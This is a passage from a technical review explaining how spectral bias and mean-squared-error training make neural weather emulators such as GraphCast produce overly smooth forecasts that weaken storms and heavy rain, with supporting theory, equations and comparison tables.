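# Spectral bias in neural networks and the smoothing of extreme events in learned geophysical forecasts

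## What does it mean for a learned forecast to be too smooth?

A learned forecast emulator is a neural network that trains on past states of the atmosphere or ocean and then predicts the next state from the current one. Emulators matched the best physics-based weather models on standard accuracy scores in 2022 and 2023, using a tiny fraction of the computation, and forecast centres now run them every day. Most early emulators produce maps of wind, rain and pressure that look slightly blurrier than their training data, and the blur gets worse the further ahead they forecast. Their storms are too weak and their heavy rain is too light. One possible explanation is spectral bias, the tendency of a neural network in training to fit the slowly varying parts of its target before the rapidly varying parts. To compare it with other explanations, we first need to know what "too smooth" means and how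 forecasters measure it.

### From one weather state to the next

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), is a good example of how an emulator works. It takes in two snapshots of the global weather, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, and predicts the next one, six hours ahead. Each snapshot holds 227 numbers (temperatures, winds, humidity and so on at various heights) for each of about a million points on a grid with a spacing of 0.25°, or 28 km at the equator. The network then uses its own prediction as input for the next step. Repeating this is called a roll-out, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

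GraphCast contains no equations of motion. Anything it captures about how air behaves comes from fitting a historical record, which for GraphCast and most other emulators is ERA5. ERA5 is a reanalysis. To produce it, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reruns a modern forecast model over past decades and corrects it with the observations of the time. The result is a set of hourly global fields on a 31 km grid, from January 1940 to the present. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis describes such products as "maps without gaps", but a physics model fills the gaps in the observations. ERA5 is therefore partly a model product, and an emulator that copied it perfectly would copy its weaknesses too.

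Learned forecasts are usually compared with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. ECMWF's *Medium-range forecasts* page describes it as a single forecast, on a grid of around 9 km, of one possible evolution of the weather over ten days. ECMWF has since made it the control member of its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. The *Medium Range Ensemble* guide marks the name HRES as obsolete, but the research literature still uses it.

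Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to minimise mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the forecast and ERA5 at each grid point. Most first-generation emulators use this loss, as does ECMWF's AIFS Single, which went into operation in February 2025 and is described in *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026). When several outcomes are possible, the forecast that minimises squared error is their average. If those outcomes place a storm in different locations, averaging them smears it out.

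### Reading a power spectrum

Any field on the globe, such as the wind at one height, can be written exactly as a sum of waves. A wave's wavenumber is the number of times it fits around the globe, so its wavelength is the Earth's circumference, about 40,000 km, divided by the wavenumber. Planetary waves, also called Rossby waves, are the large meanders of the jet stream. They have wavenumbers around 5 and wavelengths near 8,000 km. Wavenumber 32 corresponds to 1,250 km, roughly the size of a winter low-pressure system. Representing the core of a hurricane takes wavenumbers in the hundreds. The shortest waves a 0.25° grid can represent are about 55 km long, at about wavenumber 720.

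Fronts are a less obvious case. A front may be a thousand kilometres long, but temperature and wind change almost abruptly across it. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* that such a near-jump spreads its energy over many wavenumbers. Removing the high wavenumbers leaves the front in place but turns the near-jump into a gentle slope.

The power spectrum records how much of a field's variance belongs to each wavenumber. For wind the variance is kinetic energy, and Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, compute it at wavenumber $k$ as

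$$E(k) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m=-k}^{k}\left(|\hat{u}_{k,m}|^2 + |\hat{v}_{k,m}|^2\right)$$

where $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{v}$ are the strengths of the eastward and northward wind in each wave, and $m$ runs over the differently oriented waves that share the wavenumber $k$. The sum ignores where the crests of the waves lie. A forecast can therefore have a perfect spectrum and put every storm in the wrong place. A good spectrum is a necessary condition for a realistic forecast and says little about an accurate one.

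A spectrum is useful here because long waves hold most of the atmosphere's kinetic energy. Garg and colleagues cite aircraft measurements in which kinetic energy falls off as $k^{-3}$ down to wavelengths of 500 to 1,000 km, and as $k^{-5/3}$ below that. If the slope changes at wavenumber 60, waves shorter than 500 km hold about 5% of the energy between wavenumbers 10 and 720. A forecast that got every longer wave exactly right but contained none of these shorter ones would still correlate with the truth at about 0.97. It would also look fine on a global map, because the long waves supply nearly all the contrast.

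Real emulators come close to this caricature. *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations* (Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed several leading weather emulators after a single step of 6 or 12 hours. Pattern correlations were around 99%, but the upper-level winds were poor at scales below about 500 km. Climate emulators, which run for years instead of days, can have the same problem. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) includes spectra from an older deterministic emulator, ACE2-ERA5, which gives one output per starting state. Its power matches ERA5's at the largest scales, starts to fall short near wavenumber 40, and is only 36% of ERA5's between wavenumbers 100 and 179 (wavelengths of roughly 220 to 400 km).

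A certain amount of blurring improves a forecast's root-mean-square error, the usual score. Lam and colleagues worried that blurring might account for GraphCast's lead over HRES, so they fitted the best possible blurring filter to both and compared them again. GraphCast had beaten HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), and after the blurring it won on 88.0%. Most of its lead therefore does not come from blurring, but the score still gives developers no reason to make forecasts sharper. ECMWF ran into this problem with the second version of AIFS Single. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the new version's forecasts look partly less smooth than the first version's, but that this did not directly improve their scores.

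### Effective resolution

Grid spacing limits the detail a model can hold, but the model's effective resolution, the smallest scale at which its forecasts still have realistic energy, is usually much coarser. The idea predates learned forecasts. In *Evaluating mesoscale NWP models using kinetic energy spectra* (2004), William Skamarock defined it for physics-based numerical weather prediction (NWP) models as the scale where a model's spectrum departs from the observed one because numerical damping has removed energy. In 2013, ECMWF compared HRES winds over the ocean with satellite measurements and put the effective resolution of HRES at three to five grid spacings.

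Emulators have no such numerical damping, but their effective resolution can be measured the same way. Kasteleyn and colleagues did this with a year of forecasts for 2020, using winds about halfway up through the mass of the atmosphere. They defined effective resolution, for which smaller values are better, as the wavelength where a forecast's energy falls below 50% of ERA5's and stays there for five consecutive wavenumbers.

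| Effective resolution (km) | 12 hours ahead | 5 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| NeuralGCM | 315 | 315 | 315 |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 | 486 | 505 |
| GraphCast | 320 | 870 | 1,127 |
| FuXi | 334 | 726 | 3,128 |

HRES stays at the finest scale the comparison can register. NeuralGCM, a hybrid that couples a physics solver to neural networks, also holds steady, at the limit of its coarser grid. The three purely learned emulators lose detail as the roll-out goes on. (For NeuralGCM the evidence conflicts: spectra in *FourCastNet 3* (2025) show it blurring progressively with lead time, much as GraphCast does.)

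A single number can also mislead. FuXi's 3,128 km at ten days suggests an extremely smooth forecast, yet Kasteleyn and colleagues found too much energy at its finest scales, possibly grid-point noise. The number depends on the cutoff too. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) set the cutoff where a forecast has lost 25% of its energy, a choice they in effect call "somewhat arbitrary", and got 1,250 km for GraphCast at five days, against 870 km in the table. They also averaged over all of GraphCast's variables and compared with the analyses that start HRES instead of with ERA5. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same cutoff, variable and reference.

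Whether a forecast is too smooth depends on the reference it is compared with. The spectra in *FourCastNet 3* show that ERA5's energy stops at wavenumber 639, because the model that produced it does not represent finer waves. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that HRES already has more fine-scale energy than ERA5 12 hours into a forecast. An emulator could therefore match ERA5's spectrum exactly and still be smoother than HRES.

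### What blurring does to a peak

Missing energy at high wavenumbers sounds abstract, but its effect on a storm is easy to calculate. Picture the storm as a round bump of wind speed with the bell-shaped profile of a Gaussian. Its width $s$ is the distance from the centre at which the excess wind has dropped to about 61% of its peak. Now blur the map by replacing each value with a weighted average of its surroundings, using Gaussian weights of width $b$. The squares of the widths add, so the blurred bump has width $\sqrt{s^2+b^2}$. Blurring moves wind around without creating or destroying any, and the total under a round bump is proportional to its height times its width squared. The height therefore has to fall, to a fraction

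$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+b^2}$$

of what it was. With a blur of 50 km, a storm core 50 km wide keeps 2,500/5,000 of its peak and so loses half. A heat dome 500 km wide keeps 250,000/252,500 and loses about 1%. Shape matters as well as size. A long straight band of rain loses height only from blurring across it, so it keeps $s/\sqrt{s^2+b^2}$, and a band 50 km wide loses 29% where the round core lost 50%.

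The same 50 km blur looks like this in the spectrum, where it multiplies the energy at wavelength $\lambda$ by $\exp(-4\pi^2 b^2/\lambda^2)$:

| Wavelength | Wavenumber | Energy left after a 50 km blur |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 km | 5 | 99.8% |
| 1,250 km | 32 | 94% |
| 500 km | 80 | 67% |
| 200 km | 200 | 8% |
| 100 km | 400 | under 0.01% |

This blur gives an effective resolution of about 380 km by the 50% rule and about 590 km by the 25% rule. GraphCast's effective resolution of 1,250 km at five days corresponds to a blur of about 107 km, which would take 82% off the peak of the 50 km storm core and 4% off the heat dome. These GraphCast estimates are only a rough guide, because an emulator does not apply one fixed filter everywhere. It smooths more where the weather is harder to predict, so a storm core that it forecasts with little uncertainty may lose much less of its peak than the formula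 implies.

Still, the calculation implies that smoothing should badly degrade forecasts of cyclone intensity, wind gusts and heavy rain but hardly affect those of large-scale heat. Subich and colleagues found roughly this pattern in GraphCast. Five days ahead of Hurricane Ian in September 2022, it placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position but made it unrealistically weak. Storm tracks depend on steering winds thousands of kilometres across, which blurring does not affect. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, GraphCast's intensities were too low, increasingly so at longer lead times, although even the HRES analyses were somewhat too weak compared with observations. Compared with weather station data, GraphCast's temperature extremes were realistic, but its wind extremes were less so.

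Learned forecasts also seem to smooth out heavy rain. Moldovan and colleagues compared the pre-operational AIFS with European station observations for 2023 and found that it forecast daily totals above 10 mm much too rarely. They suggest smoothing as a likely reason, but they also note that AIFS uses a 0.25° grid, while the physics-based model uses a 0.1° grid. A coarse grid cell averages out a downpour even if the network adds no smoothing.

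The heat dome half of the calculation is more useful for identifying causes. If an emulator underforecasts a heatwave 500 km across by several degrees, something other than a blur of this size must be the cause.

### Two meanings of "spectral bias"

The literature uses "spectral bias" in two senses. Lai and colleagues define it as a tendency of neural networks to capture certain frequencies of their training data preferentially, in practice the large scales over the small. This definition concerns training, where at a given moment the network has fitted the low frequencies well and the high ones badly.

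Other authors apply the term to the finished forecast. In *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026), spectral bias means the error in the emulator's predicted spectrum, whatever its cause. This includes the high-wavenumber deficit caused by minimising mean squared error (MSE), which Garg and colleagues call "MSE-induced spectral blurring". A network could have this deficit even if it learned all frequencies at the same speed. Even Lai and colleagues use the term in both senses, since they illustrate the training tendency with the spectrum of one-step weather forecasts.

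Calling the missing energy "spectral bias" assumes a cause for it. From here on, "spectral bias" means only the order in which a network fits frequencies during training, and "small-scale deficit" means the energy missing from a forecast at high wavenumbers, whatever the cause. How much of the deficit comes from spectral bias is an open question, and the answer depends first on why networks have the bias.

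## Why do neural networks learn low frequencies first?

Two groups independently reported in the summer of 2018 that neural networks learn low frequencies first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) called this "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, and weather researchers later adopted the term. A month later, Zhi-Qin John Xu, Yaoyu Zhang and Yanyang Xiao described it as the "frequency principle" in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), limiting their claim to targets dominated by low frequencies. Both papers addressed an older, general puzzle about neural networks rather than a question about weather. Networks with far more parameters than training examples can memorise even random labels, yet they usually work well on new data. If training fits smooth functions before jagged ones, that would help explain this.

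### The first experiments

Rahaman and colleagues trained a network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. The curve was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, and the network trained on 200 points of it for 80,000 steps. They measured the Fourier spectrum of the network's output during training and found that the network learned the waves in order from the lowest frequency to the highest. The order was the same when they repeated the experiment with amplitudes that rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, so that the high frequencies made up most of the error.

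They also changed the weights of a trained network in random directions to see which parts of the learned function would survive. The high frequencies faded under much smaller changes than the low ones. A network can apparently produce fast oscillations only if many weights are finely tuned to one another, and gradual training takes time to reach such settings.

Real data are harder to study this way because computing a full Fourier transform over hundreds of input dimensions is infeasible. Rahaman and colleagues instead added a wave-shaped error to the training labels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A slowly varying error spoiled the network's performance on clean test labels. A rapidly varying error barely affected its best performance, because the network fitted the true labels early in training and the added error only later.

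Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, tested more datasets and larger networks, including VGG16, a standard image classifier. They split the labels into a smooth part and a remainder by averaging each image's label with those of similar images. In every case the error in the smooth part fell much faster than the error in the remainder. They also solved Poisson's equation, a standard equation of physics, with a neural network and the Jacobi method, a classical step-by-step solver. The network fitted the low frequencies first, while the Jacobi method fitted the high ones first. The low-to-high order must therefore come from how networks are built and trained, not from step-by-step improvement in general.

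### The gradient in a small tanh network

Xu and colleagues explained the order with a network that has one input, one output and one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\sum_j a_j \tanh(w_j x+b_j)$$

Each hidden unit contributes one copy of tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. Training adjusts the weights $w_j$ and $a_j$ and the offsets $b_j$. A larger $w_j$ makes the curve steeper. In this calculation, the frequency $k$ measures how fast the output oscillates as the input $x$ changes, and is different from the wavenumber of a weather map.

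The Fourier transform of a single unit has size

$$\frac{\pi}{|w_j|\,\sinh\!\left(\pi |k|/2|w_j|\right)}$$

which shrinks like $\exp(-\pi|k|/2|w_j|)$ once $k$ is large. In other words, a smooth curve contains almost no fast oscillation. Now let $A(k)$ be the size of the error that remains at frequency $k$, so that this frequency contributes $L(k)=\frac12A(k)^2$ to the loss. By a standard result, Parseval's theorem, these contributions add up to the ordinary squared error. Adjusting a parameter can change the output at frequency $k$ only to the extent that its unit contains that frequency. The gradient is therefore roughly

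$$\left|\frac{\partial L(k)}{\partial \theta_j}\right| \approx A(k)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\pi|k|}{2|w_j|}\right)F_j(k)$$

where $\theta_j$ is any parameter of unit $j$ and $F_j(k)$ varies much more slowly than the exponential. The remaining error sets how much there is to correct, and the exponential sets how strongly the parameters respond to it.

Suppose the errors at $k=1$ and $k=5$ are equally large. For a unit with weight 1, the exponential is about 535 times larger at $k=1$, so the low frequency determines nearly every update. Once its error is close to zero, its gradient is too, and the next frequency then determines the updates. For a unit with weight 5, the ratio is only 3.5. Xu and colleagues proved a theorem about this effect for small weights, covering any two frequencies that the network has not yet fitted. As the weights shrink towards zero, the share of weight settings for which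 the lower frequency has the larger gradient in every parameter approaches 100%, and the shortfall shrinks exponentially.

The theorem suggests that large initial weights should destroy the order, and Xu and colleagues observed this when they trained a network to predict the brightness of a photograph's pixels from their coordinates. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.08, the main frequencies converged from low to high. When it was 1, they converged in no clear order, and the network still fitted its training pixels but produced very noisy output at the others.

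The strength of the bias also depends on the activation function, the curve that each unit applies. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its sharp corner gives it far more high-frequency content than a tanh curve has. Between $k=1$ and $k=10$, the Fourier transform of a tanh unit with weight 1 shrinks by a factor of about 1.4 million, and that of a ReLU unit by a factor of 100. Rahaman and colleagues proved that the spectrum of a deep ReLU network also falls as a power of $k$, with an exponent that depends on the direction in input space. The bias is therefore milder in ReLU networks but still present. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the argument to general deep networks, where the smoothness of the network determines how fast the loss gradient falls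 off with frequency.

### The kernel picture

The tanh calculation gives the order of learning but not the time each frequency takes. For that, theorists use the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a change that training makes at one input spills over to other inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output and $e(x')$ its error at a training point $x'$. One small step of gradient descent on squared error changes the output at $x$ by an amount proportional to

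$$-\sum_{x'} K(x,x')\,e(x'), \qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x')$$

where $\nabla_w f$ lists how the output responds to each weight. The kernel $K$ is large when the same weights control the output at both points, which usually means that the points are close together. In an extremely wide network each weight moves so little during training that $K$ stays practically constant. The errors then obey a linear equation, and they split into independent components that each shrink at a fixed rate:

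$$e_i(t)=e_i(0)\,\exp(-\lambda_i t)$$

The rates $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the components are sine and cosine waves. On a sphere they are spherical harmonics, the same waves that meteorologists use to compute weather spectra.

The slow waves have the large eigenvalues because their error has the same sign over a whole neighbourhood, so corrections at neighbouring points reinforce one another. These corrections mostly cancel when the error flips sign every short distance.

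Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. On a circle, the eigenvalues fall with frequency $k$ as $1/k^2$. On an ordinary sphere, learning times grow roughly as $k^3$. The table applies these two rules when the error at $k=1$ has fallen to 1% of its starting value.

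| Frequency $k$ | Error left if $\lambda=1/k^2$ (circle) | Error left if $\lambda=1/k^3$ (sphere) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 32% | 56% |
| 5 | 83% | 96% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The $k=10$ error takes 100 times as much training as the $k=1$ error to fall to 1% on the circle, and 1,000 times as much on the sphere.

To test the rule, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one pure frequency $k$ at a time and counted the passes through the data needed to cut the error to 5%. On the circle, the number of passes grew as $k$ to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, both for shallow networks and for deep ones with up to ten hidden layers. On the sphere, the power was between 2.74 and 3.13. The gap between low and high frequencies can be much wider when the target mixes them. When one network had to fit waves of frequency 4 and 14 together, it captured the lower frequency after 50 passes and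 the whole function only after about 22,000, whereas the $k^2$ rule alone would suggest a ratio of about 12.

In one test, Basri and colleagues distinguished the kernel explanation from the vaguer idea that networks learn smoother functions more easily. Without the offsets $b_j$, the kernel's eigenvalues are exactly zero for all odd frequencies from 3 upwards. Such a network should learn $k=4$ but not the smoother $k=3$, and they observed this. With the offsets restored, odd and even frequencies converged at similar rates.

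Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a more general result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for any target function. After $T$ training steps, the error in the components with the largest eigenvalues is at most

$$2(1-\lambda)^T$$

times its starting size plus a small constant, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue in the group. The result requires enough training examples and a wide enough network, and components with smaller eigenvalues require more of both. When inputs lie evenly on a sphere in $D$ dimensions, the eigenvalue for degree $k$ is at least of order $k^{-D}$ for very high degrees, which matches the rates that Basri and colleagues found on the circle and the ordinary sphere. A lower bound on an eigenvalue guarantees a minimum speed of learning, however. It shows that low frequencies are fast and does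 not by itself show that high ones are slow. The evidence for slowness comes from the exact formulas of Basri and colleagues and from experiments. In those of Cao and colleagues, components of degree 1, 2 and 4 converged in that order even when the higher ones were larger, and the ordering survived three uneven distributions of inputs that the sphere calculation does not cover.

The main weakness of the kernel theory is that it assumes extremely wide networks. The theorem that Basri and colleagues relied on requires a number of hidden units that grows with the seventh power of the number of training points. For their 1,001 points that is about $10^{21}$ units, ignoring constant factors, but they obtained good agreement with 4,000. So the theory works even when the conditions of its proof are not met, at least for small problems. Basri and colleagues leave open whether it describes large practical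 systems, whose weights may move a lot during training.

### Changing the order on purpose

If the kernel explains the bias, changing the kernel should change the bias. One way to change the kernel is to alter the inputs. Suppose a network receives a position $x$ on a circle as the pair $(\cos x, \sin x)$ and has to learn $\sin 10x$, a target of frequency 10. If the input is instead $(\cos 10x, \sin 10x)$, the target is the second number of the pair. That makes it a function of frequency 1 in the new input, and under the $1/k^2$ rule the network learns it 100 times faster. But this input repeats ten times around the circle, so the network can no longer produce anything that varies more slowly. Practical versions therefore supply many frequencies at once. Matthew Tancik and colleagues introduced this technique, known as Fourier features, for image reconstruction in 2020.

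Rahaman and colleagues had already found the same effect in a different setting. They placed the training inputs along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained a network to fit waves that ran along the curve. The bias weakened as the number of petals increased. With many petals, the input coordinates themselves oscillate quickly along the curve, so a fast wave along it can be a fairly smooth function of position in the plane.

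Multi-stage networks keep the inputs unchanged. A first network fits the target, a second fits the remaining error, and their outputs are added together. The remaining error consists mostly of high frequencies, which the second network can fit without having to correct a large low-frequency error at the same time. Lai and colleagues report that combining small networks in this way substantially reduces spectral bias. They also list random Fourier features as a promising remedy, with an example in which a network reconstructs a turbulent flow.

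All of these interventions shift the bias in the direction the theory predicts, which suggests that researchers understand it well in small networks with few inputs. A weather emulator has far more inputs, and it is not clear that its frequencies are the same kind that the theory describes.

### From the network's inputs to the weather map

Xu and colleagues state that their principle is about response frequency, not image frequency. Response frequency is how fast a network's output changes as its input values change. Image frequency is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A digit classifier with a high response frequency might change its answer when a single pixel gets slightly darker, whether the image is blurry or sharp.

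When a network's input is a position, fine spatial detail in its output is also fast variation with respect to the input. This was true in the photograph experiment, where the input was pixel coordinates, and it would be true of a network that took in latitude and longitude and returned the temperature there. The sphere results would apply directly to the temperature network, and under the $k^3$ rule it would take 64,000 times as long to learn wavenumber 200 as wavenumber 5.

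Most emulators take a weather state as input, rather than a position. GraphCast, for example, takes the current weather over the whole globe. Response frequency then describes how the forecast changes when, say, the humidity over Spain rises a little, whereas the small-scale deficit concerns how the forecast varies between neighbouring grid points.

Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, attribute the instability of weather emulators in long runs to spectral bias and propose a training method, FouRKS, to counter it. Their derivation repeats Xu and colleagues' tanh calculation for a network with a single number $u$ as input and a function $f(u)$ as target. In that calculation, $k$ is the frequency of $f$ with respect to $u$. They then treat $k$ as a spatial wavenumber, giving no argument for this in the derivation,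 and conclude that emulators learn large scales and neglect small ones.

A function can have a low response frequency and still produce an output full of fine detail. For example, a forecast that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's preserves every small-scale feature of today's map. Its output equals its input, so it is a linear function, and linear functions are among the easiest for a network to learn in the kernel theory.

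A physical argument narrows the gap, though it is no substitute for a theorem. Imagine a ripple in humidity with wavelength $\ell$ that a uniform wind $U$ carries along for a time $\Delta t$. The forecast at position $x$ is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (x-U\Delta t)}{\ell}\right)$$

The wind $U$ is one of the emulator's inputs, and the forecast at $x$ goes through a full cycle each time $U$ changes by $\ell/\Delta t$. With a six-hour step, a ripple 5,000 km long requires a change of 231 m/s, which is larger than any that occurs in the atmosphere. A ripple 200 km long requires only 9 m/s, which is common. Small features that move with the wind therefore have a high response frequency, which increases with the length of the time step. By this argument, spectral bias should affect small moving features, such as fronts and rain bands, more than stationary features of the same size, such as the temperature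 contrast along a mountain range.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues add a second explanation that does apply to spatial wavenumbers, which is that small scales have little energy. In their simplified atmosphere simulation, the power at the largest and smallest scales differs by a factor of about a million. The error $A(k)$ is therefore tiny at high wavenumbers, which makes the gradient tiny, and they conclude that the weights practically stop updating. But a small component also needs only a small correction. In the kernel picture, the fraction by which an error shrinks in a given time doesn't depend on its starting size, and in the experiments of Rahaman and colleagues, networks still learned slow waves first when the fast waves had larger amplitudes. Low energy better explains why errors remain at small scales when training ends. Developers usually stop when the total loss stops improving,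 and by then small-scale errors barely affect that total.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' strongest claim is that more data, longer training or a larger network cannot reduce the bias. This goes beyond the theory and partly contradicts it. The factor $\exp(-\lambda t)$ approaches zero with longer training for every positive $\lambda$, and Cao and colleagues proved that wider networks with more data learn components that narrower ones miss. If an emulator's deficit persisted after unlimited training, something other than the order in which networks learn frequencies would have to cause it.

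Work on other large networks offers only partial guidance. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) developed ways to measure the bias in modern image classifiers and found it there too. It also found that the bias is sensitive to the low image frequencies that dominate natural photographs, so the two kinds of frequency are related in practice. That relationship concerns the images a network receives, however, whereas an emulator's deficit is in the maps it produces. The flower experiments suggest that the bias in an emulator could be much weaker than the circle and sphere formulas imply. This would be the case if real weather states, which make up a tiny and presumably intricate part of all possible combinations of input numbers, resemble a flower with many petals.

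The best evidence that spectral bias affects emulators comes from a test on a simplified atmosphere. Chattopadhyay and colleagues simulated a two-layer quasi-geostrophic flow, a standard reduced model of the jet stream, and trained a U-Net, a common type of convolutional network, to predict its next state. The emulator missed the small scales from the first step. If the training data kept the simulation's full grid, averaging over several possible outcomes cannot explain the missing detail, because the inputs contained the complete state of a simulation that follows fixed equations, and there was essentially only one correct next state. Spectral bias is a possible explanation, but the U-Net had only about 100,000 parameters and may have been too small for the task.

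They also trained a U-Net on ERA5. It missed the small scales too, but the cause is harder to identify. The inputs were three fields on a coarse 2° grid, which describe only a fraction of the atmosphere. Many next states are compatible with such an input, so training on squared error would blur the forecast even without spectral bias.

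## How much of the smoothing comes from the training loss?

A network with no spectral bias, unlimited capacity and unlimited training data would still produce forecasts smoother than real weather if trained on mean squared error. This follows from the mathematics of squared error, so it would be true of any forecaster who tried to minimise it.

### Why the best guess is a blur

Suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B tomorrow, with equal probability, and nothing in today's weather shows which. The storm's extra wind counts as 1 and calm as 0, and a forecast's error is the sum of the squared errors at the two towns. A forecast of the full storm at A has an error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, so 1 on average. A forecast of no storm always has an error of 1. A forecast of half a storm at each town always has an error of 0.5, the lowest of the three, even though that outcome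 can't happen.

That forecast is the conditional mean, the average of the outcomes possible given the starting state. The error of 2 is called the double penalty, because a misplaced storm adds error once where it occurred and again where it was forecast. In this example, someone who correctly expects a storm and guesses its location scores no better on average than someone who forecasts calm.

Subich and colleagues worked out how much smoothing is optimal. Let $Y$ be the true value of some weather quantity, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let $X$ be a forecast of it with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two. The expected squared error is

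$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-Y)^2\right]=\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho$$

Multiplying a forecast by a constant changes $\sigma$, but raising $\rho$ requires better knowledge of the weather. For a fixed positive $\rho$, the error is smallest when $\sigma=\rho$, where it equals $1-\rho^2$. This forecast has $\rho$ times the true amplitude and $\rho^2$ times the true energy. A forecast with the same $\rho$ but realistic variability, $\sigma=1$, has an error of $2(1-\rho)$.

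| Correlation $\rho$ | Energy kept by the best forecast | Its squared error | Squared error at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.91 | 1.40 |

Smoothing has little effect on the error when the forecast is good. Once the correlation falls below 0.5, a forecast with realistic variability has a larger error than a forecast of average conditions, which has a normalized error of 1.

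The squared error of a global map is a sum over wavenumbers, so the same trade-off applies at each wavenumber separately. The correlation between forecast and truth at one wavenumber $k$ is called the coherence, $C(k)$. If $P_x(k)$ and $P_y(k)$ are the energies of the forecast and the truth, then

$$\text{MSE}=\sum_k\left[P_x(k)+P_y(k)-2\sqrt{P_x(k)\,P_y(k)}\;C(k)\right]$$

and the error is smallest when the ratio of the amplitudes, $\sqrt{P_x/P_y}$, equals the coherence. Forecasts usually have high coherence for long waves and low coherence for short ones, so the optimum keeps the long waves almost intact and removes most of the short ones.

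Uncertainty does not make this much smoothing inevitable. Subich and colleagues also calculated the best amplitude under a likelihood criterion, which scores a forecast as a probability distribution. That amplitude never falls below about 0.66 of the true amplitude, a minimum it reaches near a correlation of 0.4. There, the forecast would keep 44% of the energy, compared with 16% under squared error. They consider the likelihood criterion impractical as a training loss because it breaks down as the correlation approaches 1.

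Garg and colleagues state the result in terms of predictability. Their theorem says that the conditional mean at lead time $\tau$ falls short of the true energy by

$$E_{\text{true}}(k)-E_{\text{MSE}}(k,\tau)=\text{Var}_k(\tau)$$

where $\text{Var}_k(\tau)$ is the variance that remains at wavenumber $k$ when the starting state is known. The proof uses the law of total variance. The total variance of the outcomes equals the variance of their conditional mean plus the average variance around that mean, and a forecast of the conditional mean contains only the first part. This agrees with the $\rho^2$ rule, because the amplitude of a conditional mean always equals its correlation with the truth.

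"Unpredictable" here means unpredictable from the network's inputs, so an emulator with few or coarse inputs has more unpredictable variance. Garg and colleagues phrase the theorem as applying to any model trained on squared error, but it describes only the forecast that minimises the loss and doesn't specify how close a real network gets to that minimum.

### Waves in the wrong place

Much of the uncertainty about a weather system concerns its position. Take a wave of amplitude $A$ and a forecast that has the right shape but is shifted by a phase angle $\varphi$, where 360° is a full wavelength. The mean squared error is

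$$A^2(1-\cos\varphi)$$

and leaving the wave out altogether costs $A^2/2$. The two are equal at 60°, so a full-strength wave scores worse than no wave as soon as it is displaced by a sixth of its wavelength. Garg and colleagues derive the same error formula but put the threshold at about half a wavelength. At half a wavelength the forecast has crests where the truth has troughs, and the error is $2A^2$, four times the cost of leaving the wave out.

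The squared error from a displacement depends strongly on scale. By the exact formula, a 50 km displacement produces about 1,300 times as much error at wavenumber 200 as at wavenumber 5, for waves of the same amplitude.

A forecaster does not have to choose between a full wave and none. If the phase error follows a normal distribution with a spread of $s$ radians, the average of all the shifted waves is the same wave with its amplitude multiplied by $\exp(-s^2/2)$, and that average is the best forecast. For a position error with spread $d$ and a wavelength $\lambda$, $s=2\pi d/\lambda$. With a spread of 100 km:

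| Wavelength | Best amplitude | Energy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 99% | 98% |
| 2,000 km | 95% | 91% |
| 1,000 km | 82% | 67% |
| 400 km | 29% | 8% |
| 200 km | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

The energy column follows the formula for a Gaussian blur of width $d$, because a blur averages many shifted copies of a map. Squared error could therefore produce GraphCast's five-day blur of about 107 km from an equal uncertainty in position alone. That much uncertainty is plausible given how far GraphCast misplaced Hurricane Ian, but one storm is weak evidence, and real forecasts are also uncertain about a storm's strength and whether it will form at all.

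### Ten emulators and their losses

Garg and colleagues compared the theory with ten emulators, which they ran from ERA5 starting states on 30 dates spread over the four seasons. They computed spectra of the wind and the geopotential height at 500 hPa, the pressure level about halfway up through the mass of the atmosphere. (Geopotential height is roughly the altitude at which the air reaches that pressure, and maps of it show the large highs and lows.)

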